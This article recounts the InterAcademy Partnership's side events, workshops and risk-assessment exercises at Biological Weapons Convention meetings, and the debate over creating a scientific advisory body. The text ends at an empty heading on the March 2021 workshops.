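# InterAcademy Partnership side events on science and technology review at Biological Weapons Convention meetings

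## The Biological Weapons Convention, its reviews of science and the InterAcademy Partnership

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans countries from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. By late 2022 it had 184 States Parties (member countries). They meet regularly in Geneva but have no standing body to advise them on what new biology means for the treaty. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of about 150 academies of science, medicine and engineering, is one of several outside organisations that have tried to provide some of this advice. Since 2006 it has briefed diplomats at side events, which are informal sessions held alongside the official meetings.

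### Why the ban needs rereading

Article I of the Convention forbids biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids equipment for using them as weapons, but it does not list specific agents. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. Holding far more than vaccine work could explain is itself a breach.

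This wording does not go out of date as a list would. The text, which negotiators finished more than fifty years ago, covers a microbe built from synthetic DNA today. But somebody has to keep working out what the words mean in practice, because nobody can judge whether a quantity or a piece of equipment has a peaceful justification without knowing what peaceful biology currently looks like. If a small bioreactor can do work that once took a large fermentation plant, an observer can infer less from a plant's size than before. The treaty's provisions on national laws, on help for a country under biological attack and on peaceful cooperation also depend on what laboratories can do.

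Any review of the Convention must "take into account any new scientific and technological developments" that bear on it. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil-society network, opens its account of the 2006 review, *Occasional Paper no. 3*, with this clause.

That review happens at a Review Conference, about every five years, after a Preparatory Committee has met to arrange it. The 2022 conference lasted three weeks. Delegations first made general statements, then went through the treaty article by article, and tried throughout to agree on a single final document by consensus. Richard Guthrie, who writes BWPP's daily reports from Geneva, pointed out in *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022) that proposals on science have to fit into one package with verification, peaceful cooperation and every other issue. A proposal on science can therefore fail because of a disagreement about a different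 issue.

Each Review Conference also sets the programme of work until the next. From the early 2000s, States Parties held a technical Meeting of Experts each year, typically in the summer, and then a Meeting of States Parties, usually in December, to consider the year's work. In 2011 they decided that reviewing science every five years was not often enough, and made the subject a standing agenda item for 2012 to 2015. According to IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, they divided the programme for 2018 to 2020 into five topics, with a separate Meeting of Experts for each. The second of these meetings, MX2, dealt with science and technology. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention (the States Parties' Working Group), which is made up of governments and has no connection with IAP's own group.

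### Scientific advice without a standing body

States Parties have mostly had to advise each other. Before a Review Conference, governments may submit papers on the scientific developments they think relevant. At first only the three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official texts, did this. Any State Party has been able to since 1986, but few have done so, and only 11 of 165 submitted papers before the 2011 conference. Some of these were thorough, and the papers covered topics from synthetic biology to drug delivery, but no body was responsible for judging between them. The standing agenda item did not help much. In its first three years, only 13 States Parties contributed a working paper or a presentation on science.

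The secretariat has partly filled this gap. States Parties first asked it for a background paper on science for the 2006 Review Conference. The Implementation Support Unit, the small office that has served the Convention since 2007, later wrote such papers for the annual meetings too, drawing on its own research and its contacts among scientists. But the unit exists mainly to run meetings and put people in touch. BWPP reported that delegations at the 2022 conference were still calling for the unit to have a science officer.

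Chairs of meetings have also invited outside experts, who attend as "guests of the meeting" and can give talks, submit papers and question other speakers. This practice began in 2005, when the subject was codes of conduct for scientists. Husbands (2015), in *Biosecurity Policy and Practice*, counted 23 scientific, professional, academic and industry bodies in the open sessions that year. Inviting guests is a good way to hear from a specialist, but the chair chooses them and each invitation covers one meeting.

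The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has a permanent organisation in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts advises its Director-General. Outside scientists therefore know where to send advice for the treaty's members. In 2002, before the treaty's first Review Conference, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry ran a workshop in Norway at the OPCW's request. The workshop brought together 79 people from 34 countries, and its results went to the board. The union held its workshops for the next two Review Conferences a year ahead, so that the board could draw on them in its report to governments.

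Husbands compares the two treaties. Workshop reports on chemistry made recommendations to the board, but those on biology gave only conclusions because the BWC had no formal channel for receiving recommendations. Biology also has perhaps a dozen international unions, whereas chemistry has one that dominates, so it was less clear who should organise the biologists. Pincock's *Call for bioweapons panel* reports that the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of science, was calling for an international advisory panel in April 2006. States Parties have argued about the idea ever since.

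### What a side event is

A side event is a briefing that a government or another organisation holds before the formal sessions, at lunchtime or in the evening, usually in a room at the Palais des Nations, the United Nations building in Geneva. Would-be hosts send a proposal form to the Implementation Support Unit, according to the side-events page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA)'s *Biological Weapons Convention*.

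Many kinds of organisation host side events. On one day of the 2022 Review Conference, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, gave a breakfast briefing on how to assess outbreaks of unknown origin, and the Chinese delegation and two universities held a lunchtime event on biosecurity education. BWPP's *The article-by-article review* (2022) covers both. South Korea and the UN's disarmament office held an event together in December 2024 (UNODA, 2024). The Biological Security Research Centre at London Metropolitan University advertised its own ninety-minute event in the flyer *Biosecurity education* (2025).

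These side events cannot make decisions, and governments do not have to attend, reply or follow up. Hosts also compete for an audience, and the opening day of the 2022 conference had five side events. But speakers do not have to keep to the official agenda or wait for consensus, and diplomats can ask scientists basic questions without stating a national position. Hosts can also give a new report directly to the people who will negotiate the next text.

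Husbands, in *Engaging Scientists to Address Implications of Advances in S&T*, lists other ways IAP takes part besides side events, namely statements in the plenary time for non-governmental organisations, presentations as guests of the chair, and workshops that report their results to the meetings. These differ in authority, since a plenary statement is made in the name of IAP or its working group, while speakers at a side event may represent their own academy or only themselves.

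### IAP and its Biosecurity Working Group

IAP began in 1993 as the InterAcademy Panel, a network to help national science academies advise their governments and the public. It later joined with the medical academies and took its present name. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, its General Assembly agreed in 2003 to establish a Biosecurity Working Group, designed especially to link with the BWC. The group formed in 2004 with the academies of China, Cuba, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States as its first members, and the Dutch academy chaired it. Its first major task was to prepare a contribution to the 2005 meetings on codes of conduct.

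What they produced was the InterAcademy Panel's *IAP Statement on Biosecurity* (2005), which IAP released just before that December's Meeting of States Parties. It sets out five principles:

- **Awareness:** scientists should consider the foreseeable consequences of their work, and refuse research that can only do harm.
- **Safety and security:** those who handle dangerous organisms or toxins should use safe and secure laboratory procedures.
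- **Education and information:** scientists should know the relevant laws and teach them.
- **Accountability:** anyone who learns of a breach of the Convention should raise it with the appropriate authorities.
- **Oversight:** people who supervise or evaluate research should promote these principles and set an example.

The group did not write a code itself because its members thought that scientists would take more ownership of codes they had drafted themselves, at national level or below. When the statement was released, 69 of IAP's 94 member academies had endorsed it, including those of China, Cuba, Israel, Russia and the United States.

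Some codes did follow. The Dutch government asked its academy to write one, and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology adopted a code of ethics after Mary Osborn represented it at a Geneva meeting. Husbands quotes Osborn as saying that listening to the meeting settled the matter. These codes show that a meeting of diplomats could prompt scientific bodies to act, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed what scientists do in the lab.

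Jo Husbands was central to much of this. She was a senior scholar at the Board on Life Sciences of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (NASEM), which became IAP's most frequent partner in Geneva. When news of her death reached the 2022 Review Conference, Guthrie wrote in that day's BWPP report that she was "perhaps the key player" in forming the 2005 text. Her accounts of IAP's work are among the best available, but she wrote them as an insider.

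The Polish Academy of Sciences had taken over the chair by 2010. It still chaired the group in August 2016, when the group addressed delegates ahead of the Eighth Review Conference in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Statement by The IAP Biosecurity Working Group* (2016). The group's 11 members at that time were all the founding academies except the Dutch, plus those of Poland, Russia, India, Pakistan, Egypt and Australia. In 2020, IAP reconstituted the group with 16 individual experts nominated by member academies and a new chair, Ann Arvin. Katherine Bowman, Husbands's colleague at NASEM, joined ex officio.

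### The workshops and the first events in Geneva

In that 2016 statement, the group said that delegates probably knew it best for its workshops on trends in science, one before each of the Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Review Conferences. For the first, on 4–6 September 2006, IAP, the Royal Society and the International Council for Science brought together 84 experts from 23 countries, according to the Royal Society's *Scientific and technological developments relevant to the Biological & Toxin Weapons Convention* (2006).

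It also led to the earliest IAP side event on record, a lunchtime seminar at the Sixth Review Conference on 21 November 2006. Rod Flower, a British pharmacologist, chaired it. Andrew Pitt of the University of Glasgow, Kathryn Nixdorff of Darmstadt University of Technology and Sergio Pastrana of the Cuban Academy of Sciences gave short talks and took questions. The Royal Society's flyer, *Recommendations of the RS-IAP-ICSU International Workshop on Science & Technology Developments* (2006), advertised the workshop's recommendations to delegates. This is slightly at odds with Husbands's later remark that reports for the BWC stop at conclusions, a restraint that may have come only with experience.

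The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Background information on scientific and technological developments* (2010) records that the organisers of the second workshop, held in Beijing from 31 October to 3 November 2010, told States Parties in advance that their report would make no policy recommendations. Flower chaired again. In his preface to the final report, the National Research Council's *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011), he writes that he had learned in 2006 that small groups needed plenty of time, and that it worked well to ask researchers only to describe the state of their field and to draw out the implications for the treaty afterwards, in discussion with technical experts from government.

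The Beijing programme followed that advice. The first day covered advances that might help someone make or spread a biological weapon, including synthetic biology, neuroscience and the behaviour of aerosols. The second covered detection, vaccines and other defences. In between, groups of about 20 people discussed the same questions: which developments of the past five years mattered most, what technical hurdles remained before they became a cause for concern, and how to keep track of them. The question about hurdles was useful because participants had to separate what a technique could already do from what its enthusiasts promised.

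Some participants gave their first impressions at a one-hour side event in Geneva on 8 December 2010, and a factual summary of the talks was ready for the Preparatory Committee in April 2011. The final report, by a committee of ten people from eight countries, had three themes: the speed of change in the life sciences, the spread of research capacity around the world and beyond traditional institutions, and the growing role of other disciplines in biology. The Implementation Support Unit, the convention's secretariat, included the report's summary in its official background paper for the Seventh Review Conference.

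Husbands argued that this activity already amounted to an informal "scientific advisory network" for the two treaties. That seems fair, but the network was fragile, and she herself called funding "a perpetual struggle". The National Research Council lists the US State Department, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and a British government programme among the backers of the Beijing project, alongside the academies and a private foundation. There is no sign that the backers steered the findings. Still, the other States Parties cannot count on a review that depends on a handful of governments and academies choosing to pay for it.

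Between Review Conferences, IAP continued to hold side events on recent science at the Meetings of Experts in Geneva, in 2012 with the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology and in 2014 with the US National Academy of Sciences and King's College London. In August 2015 it held a workshop, timed for that year's Meeting of Experts, on using microbes to manufacture chemicals and biological products. The third large workshop was held in Warsaw that September, and its organisers released the report at a side event during the December Meeting of States Parties. In April 2016, during the Preparatory Committee for the Eighth Review Conference, IAP and the Royal Society held a meeting on how the Convention might create its own formal review process, a question that the Beijing organisers had kept out of their report.

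## Side events from 2016 to 2019: genome editing, synthetic biology and methods for judging risk

At the April 2016 meeting, experts from 13 countries discussed two designs for a formal science review: a small committee of experts nominated by governments, and a meeting open to any State Party. They did not settle on either. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2016), participants also said it was hard to get what people said at side events into the Convention's formal work, a problem that affected IAP directly.

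IAP organised or took part in at least eight more side events by the end of 2019. The attendance figures below are IAP's own.

| Date | Hosts | Subject | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2016 | Ukraine, with the US National Academy of Sciences | Education, outreach and policy advice | More than 60 |
| 15 November 2016 | US National Academy of Sciences | Science advice from IAP and its members | More than 20 |
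| 7 December 2017 | IAP | Academies' work with scientists on biosecurity | No figure |
| 9 August 2018 | IAP and NASEM | Security and governance of modern biotechnology | More than 60 |
| 5 December 2018 | NASEM | Oversight of dual-use research | About 60 |
| 2 August 2019 | IAP and NASEM | Frameworks for judging risks and benefits | About 60 |
| 4 December 2019 | IAP and NASEM | Results of a trial of those frameworks | No figure |
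| 5 December 2019 | IAP, NASEM, the European Union, UNODA and Johns Hopkins University | Global trends in the life sciences | No figure |

### Outreach and science advice, 2016 and 2017

The August 2016 event took place during the Preparatory Committee for the Eighth Review Conference. Serhiy Komisarenko of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences chaired it with Jo Husbands. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP against bioweapons* (2016), Komisarenko spoke about teaching Ukrainian researchers ethics and scientific responsibility. Zabta Shinwari of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences described a project to raise awareness of dual-use research (peaceful research whose results could also cause harm) among biotechnology students in remote areas. IAP had supported the project, according to Peter McGrath's *Contributions of IAP and its Biosecurity Working Group to the BWC* (2016). Bert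 Rima of Queen's University Belfast presented a report by European academies on gain-of-function research, in which scientists modify viruses to understand how they work and whether they could cause a pandemic. McGrath, IAP's coordinator, finished with an overview of IAP's work.

UNODA's programme also lists a talk by Kadiatou Dao of Mali's National Institute of Public Health Research. But IAP named only the other four speakers, as did Guthrie in BWPP's *The re-opening of the BWC Preparatory Committee* (2016), so Dao may not have spoken.

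Most of these talks covered what scientists should know about the treaty. In the main meeting, where Russia had proposed a scientific advisory committee, diplomats were discussing their own need for advice on the science.

UNODA's programme for the Eighth Review Conference lists a lunchtime session on 15 November 2016, hosted by the US National Academy of Sciences, on science advice from IAP and its members. IAP hosted no event of its own at the conference. The session's speakers were Husbands, Tracey Elliott of IAP and Liz Bohm of the Royal Society, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *The Eighth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2016). They covered IAP's review of scientific trends, academies' work on genome editing and a new IAP project on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Two other side events ran at the same hour, which may help explain the small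 audience.

The review of trends came from the 2015 Warsaw workshop. Participants had concluded that the technological barriers to acquiring and using a biological weapon had "significantly eroded" since the previous Review Conference, according to the Royal Society's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*. They had also found no developments that the treaty failed to cover.

IAP had hoped that its reports would help the conference decide on a more formal process for science advice, but governments could not even agree on a programme of work for the following years. They left that decision to the December 2017 Meeting of States Parties, as Guthrie recounts in CBW Events' *The 2019 Meeting of States Parties* (2019).

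IAP took part in that 2017 meeting in three ways. On 5 December, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London read a joint statement from 19 non-governmental organisations, which 40 individuals had also signed. It urged States Parties to make progress in four areas: tracking advances in science, reassurance and transparency, the structure of the work between Review Conferences, and funding. IAP endorsed the statement, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2017).

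Husbands then gave a short statement for IAP and its Biosecurity Working Group, reporting on a recent genome editing workshop, announcing another workshop for 2018 and inviting delegates to IAP's side event two days later. IAP did not ask governments to change anything in this statement, although it was willing to back a call for reform made elsewhere.

The US funder Open Philanthropy paid for the side event, at which speakers from four countries described what academies and related bodies were doing at home. Nisreen Al-Hmoud of Jordan's Royal Scientific Society argued for involving everyone in what she called the "life sciences soup". Shinwari spoke again about Pakistan. Iqbal Parker covered southern Africa, where South Africa's academy had produced a report on the country's biosafety and biosecurity. Ursula Jenal, of the Swiss Academy of Sciences' Forum for Genetic Research, discussed teaching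 researchers how others might misuse their work. These were examples of putting the treaty into practice, but such activities provide little evidence of whether researchers behaved differently afterwards.

### Three reports in 2018

The 2017 meeting agreed at the last minute on a new programme that gave IAP a better opening. MX2 had two days for science, and genome editing was its special topic for 2018. On its first day, 9 August, IAP and NASEM held a lunchtime event, chaired by McGrath, on three pieces of work by academies. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Academy activities presented to Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2018), the OPCW and the delegations of Belgium, Brazil, China, Cuba, Germany, Greece, Hungary and Switzerland sent representatives. UNODA's programme shows that Russia held its own event on synthetic biology across the corridor at the same time.

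Rima presented the first report, on a workshop that IAP had organised with NASEM, the German academy Leopoldina and the European Academies Science Advisory Council at Herrenhausen Palace in Hannover in October 2017. More than 100 scientists, policy specialists and security experts discussed the benefits and possible misuse of genome editing. They were concerned that tools such as CRISPR-Cas9, which lets researchers alter DNA at a chosen point, were spreading quickly among countries with different rules for research. IAP had told States Parties in its December statement that participants recognised the importance of open dialogue and of a research culture that builds trust through responsibility and integrity. These conclusions were rather general, and IAP described the workshop as the beginning of a dialogue.

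The second report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, was more specific. A NASEM committee under Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, had used a set of criteria to rate how much each capability arising from synthetic biology should worry the US Department of Defense. Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018) describes one capability whose prospects depended on better knowledge of the microbiome, the community of microbes that live in and on the body. The committee rated it medium-high for how usable the technology was and high for mitigation, which in effect means it saw few ways to prevent or limit an attack. It expected the capability to be of high concern in the near future.

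Imperiale's committee did not assess benefits, which were outside its remit. That was reasonable for a defence ministry but a problem at the Geneva meetings, because States Parties had told MX2 to pay "particular attention to positive implications" of new science. BWPP's *MX2* (2018) mentions many reminders from the floor not to overlook benefits when discussing risks.

Katherine Bowman of NASEM gave the third talk, on a workshop in Zagreb that June. NASEM and IAP had organised it with the Croatian Academy of Sciences and Arts and the Croatian Society of Biosafety and Biosecurity. The workshop was meant to help scientists, officials and security experts find common ground on how countries should govern dual-use research, and ways to continue the discussion.

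The August event had some connection to the formal meeting. Imperiale presented the synthetic biology report in the MX2 plenary on the same day, as a guest of the meeting, and delegations referred to the Herrenhausen report in their own discussions. The side event probably deserves little of the credit for this, since genome editing was already on the agenda and a joint paper by non-governmental organisations had also drawn attention to the Herrenhausen report. The material went no further that year, and the December Meeting of States Parties recorded that it had reached no consensus on the deliberations of the Meetings of Experts.

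NASEM launched the full Zagreb report at a side event on 5 December, during that meeting. Alemka Markotic, representing the two Croatian organisations, chaired the event. James Revill of the University of Sussex, the report's main author, outlined its conclusions, McGrath put them in the context of IAP's earlier work, and Bowman discussed next steps. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Further IAP engagement with BWC* (2018) lists Australia, China, Italy, Malaysia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the States Parties in the audience.

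A week earlier, news had broken that a Chinese scientist had produced gene-edited twins. The discussion turned to codes of conduct, for which China and Pakistan had proposed a model that August, and to how to ensure that all scientists complied with them. Although the case had nothing to do with weapons, it was awkward for a programme that relied so heavily on raising awareness, because a scientist can know the rules and still ignore them.

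### Two frameworks for judging risk

In 2019 IAP and NASEM moved from presenting reports to testing a method for assessing risk. States Parties had discussed risk assessment since the mid-2000s but had no method they all accepted, so two governments could disagree about the same experiment without being able to say where their reasoning differed.

A qualitative framework is meant to help with this. It is an agreed list of questions that a group works through using judgement instead of calculation. Bowman, Husbands and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science and Technology* that numerical models look more objective but need a lot of data, and can give false confidence when the data are poor. Qualitative methods are more flexible, but irrelevant factors can sway the result if the group isn't careful.

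The first framework that IAP and NASEM chose was the one from Imperiale's committee. It has four factors:

- usability of the technology, or how readily someone could use it
- usability as a weapon, or whether it could help to make and deliver one
- requirements of actors, meaning the expertise and resources they would need
- potential for mitigation, meaning how well existing measures could prevent, deter or limit an attack, or trace its source

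Each factor has more detailed questions beneath it. Users consider the factors one at a time and then combine them into an overall level of concern. They can also note which technical barriers limit a capability, so that they know what to watch. The framework does not include guidance on what to do about the risk.

The second does. Jonathan Tucker, a US specialist in chemical and biological non-proliferation, set it out in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012). It is a decision tree, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *Assessing the Potential Biosecurity Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science* (2019) describes its main steps:

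1. Assess the risk of misuse, including how easy misuse would be and how much harm it could do.
2. Assess governability, or how far rules and other measures could control the technology.
3. Select the kinds of governance that might apply.
4. Compare their costs and benefits and choose a response, which may simply be to keep monitoring the technology.

Neither framework gives users a systematic way to judge a technology's potential benefits, although Tucker's tree weighs the costs and benefits of each response. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, a later paper on the NASEM framework, says the framework is probably adequate for conventional biological agents but may work less well when a technology has no use with such agents and threatens, for example, a country's economy.

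### The exercise of 1 August 2019

IAP and NASEM tried out both frameworks in Geneva on 1 August 2019, when MX2 paused for the Swiss national holiday. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funded the project. IAP's first account gives more than 25 invited experts from about 20 countries, while its later report gives 30 participants from 17 countries and three international organisations. The participants worked in fields including the life sciences, chemistry, public health and security policy, and many were not native English speakers.

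The participants split into two groups of about 12 to 15. Each group applied both frameworks to two invented cases. In the first, researchers developing a vaccine against a new virus in livestock ended up with a strain that could spread to humans. They had shared some of their findings before anyone recognised the problem. In the second, scientists had engineered a common gut bacterium to treat a serious hospital infection and built in a safeguard to stop it surviving outside its intended use.

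Both groups were more worried about the virus than the bacterium, whichever framework they used. The Tucker framework gave a faster first screening of the risk of misuse, while the NASEM framework went into more technical detail. Bowman and colleagues concluded that people from many countries and fields could apply the frameworks successfully, "suggesting they are widely useful".

The matching results are weaker evidence than they look. To make the comparison fair, the organisers used only the technology assessment from Tucker's framework, the part that most resembles NASEM's. The same people applied both frameworks to the same cases, so their first conclusions could easily have influenced their second. The cases also differed so much in risk that, even without a framework, most people would worry more about an animal virus that has become able to infect humans than about a medicine with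 a safety switch. A harder test would have used two cases of similar risk, given each framework to a different group, and had a third group judge the cases without one.

The group discussions are more persuasive evidence. When members disagreed, they sometimes found that they had read a question differently or had different circumstances in mind. One person might be picturing a large, well-funded laboratory and another a small one with few resources. Working through the framework together let them find the source of the disagreement quickly and often resolve it. This is an advantage for diplomats, who negotiate across languages and professions. Still, the evidence comes from the organisers' own account, and two of the article's six authors, Bowman and Kara Morgan of Ohio State University, had helped to develop the frameworks.

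A one-day trial with about 30 people could show that the method was workable, but not that its verdicts were right, since the cases were invented and had no known outcomes to check against. It also could not show that governments with opposing interests would be as cooperative as invited experts. The organisers called the project an experiment, did not recommend adopting either framework, and said that further trials should involve other users and different kinds of cases.

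Participants disagreed on two points that more trials might not settle. The first was whether to use Tucker's full decision tree, which ends in policy options. Some liked the idea, but others thought States Parties would see it as outside experts intruding on their authority. The second was how to assess benefits, which the group discussed in its last session. Some wanted to use the same factors as for risk, because a technology that is easy to use is easier both to misuse and to benefit from. Others wanted categories that reflected what countries hope to gain, such as better public health or agriculture. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP at the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, published soon after the event, says participants agreed that the frameworks for risk and benefit should be similar. But the later IAP report and the journal article both describe the question as unresolved,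 and their fuller accounts are more convincing.

### Taking the results to States Parties

IAP and NASEM presented the results at a breakfast side event the next morning, 2 August. McGrath chaired it, Bowman and Nancy Connell of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarised the exercise, and Morgan joined them for questions. The audience of about 60 included delegates from India, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as young scientists whom UNODA had invited to Geneva for a workshop. One student who attended wrote in The Trench's *Blog 2* (2019) that the session was enlightening and left enough time for questions. The post calls the planned framework "quantitative", but the speakers were proposing a qualitative one.

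Later that morning Bowman reported to the MX2 plenary as a guest of the meeting. Delegates asked whether a framework could assess risks and benefits at the same time, how it might work at national or regional level, and what part industry experts could play. Bowman and colleagues mention only the questions about industry and benefits, and take them as a sign of "significant awareness" of the approach's value. Two questions are weak evidence for that, and a better sign of interest is that governments were already writing about the subject. The United States had submitted a paper discussing both frameworks, and the United Kingdom proposed that the meeting look at how it might use existing ones, as Guthrie reported in BWPP's *The conclusion of MX2 and a look to MX3 on national implementation* (2019).

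IAP and NASEM released their written report at another breakfast event on 4 December 2019, during the Meeting of States Parties. IAP's *Qualitative Frameworks to Assess Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science* misdates this event to 2018, but UNODA's programme confirms that it was in 2019, and the exercise did not take place until August of that year. The speakers were Husbands and Connell. Connell introduced the report, then questioned people who had taken part in the exercise. They said it helped to use more than one framework, and Connell announced that IAP intended to run similar exercises with more people from the military, business and universities. The schedule in IAP's *Assessing the Potential Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science and Technology* (2019) left ten minutes for general discussion.

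That same day, States Parties discussed the results of MX2 in the main meeting. Guthrie wrote that they recognised identifying risks and benefits as challenging. They wanted to know how policymakers should act on a risk once it had been identified, and some worried that too much emphasis on risk would hold back peaceful research. The NASEM framework does not address what to do about an identified risk, and Tucker's does so only in the later steps that the August exercise had left out.

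At the final event, on 5 December, IAP and NASEM joined the European Union, UNODA and Johns Hopkins to discuss trends in the life sciences that might affect the Convention. The speakers included officials, Johns Hopkins researchers and people from Jordan, Mexico, the Philippines, South Africa and Ukraine. These five countries had hosted EU-supported regional meetings on the Convention in 2017 and 2018, for which IAP and NASEM had suggested speakers and helped find participants.

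## The case for a scientific advisory body and the Ninth Review Conference, 2020 to 2022

The 2019 exercise had tested ways of judging a new technology, but the Convention still had no standing body to use them. Governments had been proposing one for decades. Argentina suggested a "periodic evaluation" of science at the first Review Conference in 1980, and the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986. The European Union called for an advisory panel in 2001.

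The Ninth Review Conference was the next chance to create a scientific advisory body. The pandemic delayed it from 2021 to the end of 2022, and BWPP's *MX2 on scientific and technological developments* (2021) shows that the last MX2 before it was also held a year late, in September 2021. In the meantime, supporters of a new body worked on its design, some with IAP's help.

Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) give the most detailed account of the options in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*. They wrote it for the autonomous United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), as part of a project with Germany and the Implementation Support Unit. They examined 20 advisory bodies outside the Convention, held 19 interviews with experts, read past proposals and surveyed States Parties.

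### The argument for a standing body

The case for a scientific advisory body begins with the growth of biology. Revill and colleagues count 492 publications on biotechnology from 31 countries in 1990, and 3,519 from 113 countries in 2018. These counts are a rough guide because they do not show which results matter for weapons, but a government that watched only a few leading laboratories would now miss much of the field. New techniques could make biological weapons look more useful or weaken export controls, but they could also help countries detect an outbreak sooner.

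Some governments are less able than others to keep up with all this. Guthrie pointed out in BWPP's first report from the 2022 conference that many States Parties have incomplete national measures, and that every country should review its measures regularly as science changes. An ongoing international review would give governments a basis for these national reviews, and would probably be most helpful to those with few specialists of their own.

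The existing meetings reviewed science and technology badly. Revill and colleagues repeat a list of faults drawn up at IAP's April 2016 meeting. States Parties fixed the topics for five years at a time. Non-specialists and policy questions took up too much of the discussion, and invited scientists found it hard to explain what their work meant for the treaty. Governments that asked specific questions did not get answers. A standing body could keep working on a question from one year to the next and report back.

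It could also give diplomats a common set of facts. The United Kingdom argued in 2016 that technical reports would provide "a more robust and comprehensive technical basis" for the Convention's other meetings. Governments with the same report might still disagree on policy, but they would have less room to dispute what a technique can do. Spain added that the body would have to be independent and "purely technical". Chatham House's *Can the Biological Weapons Convention address new biothreats?* (2021) also called for an independent technical body, which could work with experts from related fields such as cyber security.

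In the UNIDIR survey, 39 of the 42 States Parties that replied called a review mechanism "important" or "essential". This probably overstates support, because 141 States Parties did not reply and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. The other three also matter, because a single government can block consensus. They said a mechanism was not justified in the "absence of a verification mechanism", or before there was an institution to carry out Article X, the treaty's provision on peaceful cooperation. Neither is an objection to scientific advice itself.

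### Objections and replies

One common worry is that politics would take over, because experts chosen by governments may defend national positions in technical language. An interviewee told Revill and colleagues that in large open meetings countries "will send who they want". Small boards have this problem too. Katie Smallwood, who studied the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, found that some members had very close relationships with their national delegations.

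The proposed remedies were modest. Of 39 governments that answered the question, 31 supported instructing participants to keep to technical matters, 26 wanted them to declare that they were acting independently, and 24 wanted them to declare competing interests. Just under half supported any check on technical credentials. A declaration is easy to sign, but it does little to make an expert independent when their career depends on the government that nominated them. A good chair and carefully worded questions might help more.

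Choosing members is harder for the BWC than for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's Director-General picks board members from national nominations, but the BWC has no director-general. Russia proposed in 2016 that the treaty's three regional groups (Western, Eastern European and Non-Aligned) should appoint a committee of 20. In 2019 Germany, with the Netherlands and Sweden, proposed a forum of 21, seven from each group, which could call on a roster of up to 20 more experts per group. Revill and colleagues note that equal shares don't account for how many countries each group contains. Governments also wanted both technical expertise and geographical balance, which can conflict in a field with only a handful of specialists worldwide.

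**Size** involves a similar compromise. The European Union has only seven chief scientific advisers, but a team of 20 researchers supports them. A group of fewer than ten cannot represent every region and discipline, and even the OPCW board's 25 members could not cover everything relevant to biology. The OPCW board invites outside speakers and sets up temporary working groups to provide expertise its permanent members lack.

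**Choosing topics** only at Review Conferences would leave the body unable to respond to a surprise for up to five years. States Parties could choose them more quickly at annual meetings, but a government could still block a topic it found awkward. One survey respondent insisted that the choice "must not be subject to 'veto'". The experts could instead choose topics within a framework that governments had agreed, although Revill and colleagues doubted that this was politically feasible.

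Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Revill and colleagues put the price of a 25-member body at $405,090 a year, not counting interpretation. Nearly half of that would pay for a full-time post in the Implementation Support Unit. Replacing the second annual meeting with online drafting would reduce the total to $329,630, and many States Parties would pay less than $100 each. It is harder to settle where the money should come from. Half of the 40 governments that answered favoured a mix of compulsory and voluntary contributions, and ten wanted only voluntary contributions, which make it difficult to plan ahead. Only 17 were willing to pay travel costs for experts from poorer countries. Without that support, a body open to experts from all countries could end up made up mostly of experts from rich ones.

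The most serious disagreement was about peaceful cooperation. Sixteen of 17 Non-Aligned respondents thought a science mechanism should deal with it, but only seven of 16 Western respondents did. Iran had argued in 2016 that science reviews should help countries share know-how and technology. A single body could assess benefits as well as risks, as 37 of 41 governments wanted. This would only partly meet Iran's aim, because a report on the benefits of a new vaccine technology does not give anyone the equipment or training to use it.

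### Three designs

The UNIDIR study sets out three models. In the limited-size model, governments would nominate 20 to 30 experts, who could serve at most two three-year terms. The experts would elect a chair and two vice-chairs, one from each regional group. They would meet in Geneva for a week each year to discuss the science and for another three days to write their report, aiming for consensus but recording minority views. Review Conferences would set the topics. Between conferences, the chairs of the annual meeting and of MX2 could consider additional topics, with support from the Implementation Support Unit.

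An open-ended body would let every State Party send experts. The United Kingdom, the United States, and Finland, Norway and Sweden jointly had each proposed a version of this in 2016, though the United States suggested limiting each country to one or two people. Such a body could cover more subjects and help experts from different countries learn from each other. Some governments also regard equal participation as a matter of principle. But an open-ended body could cost more, and it would be harder to produce usable advice with different people attending each time.

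In the survey, 23 governments preferred limited participation and 12 preferred some kind of open participation. Western and Non-Aligned countries were each divided on this.

The hybrid model is meant to avoid a choice between an open body and a small one. A body open to experts from all States Parties gathers views, and an expert group small enough to write the advice then analyses them. The argument over selection remains, because someone has to choose the smaller group, and that group would have most of the influence over the advice.

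### The workshops of March 2021

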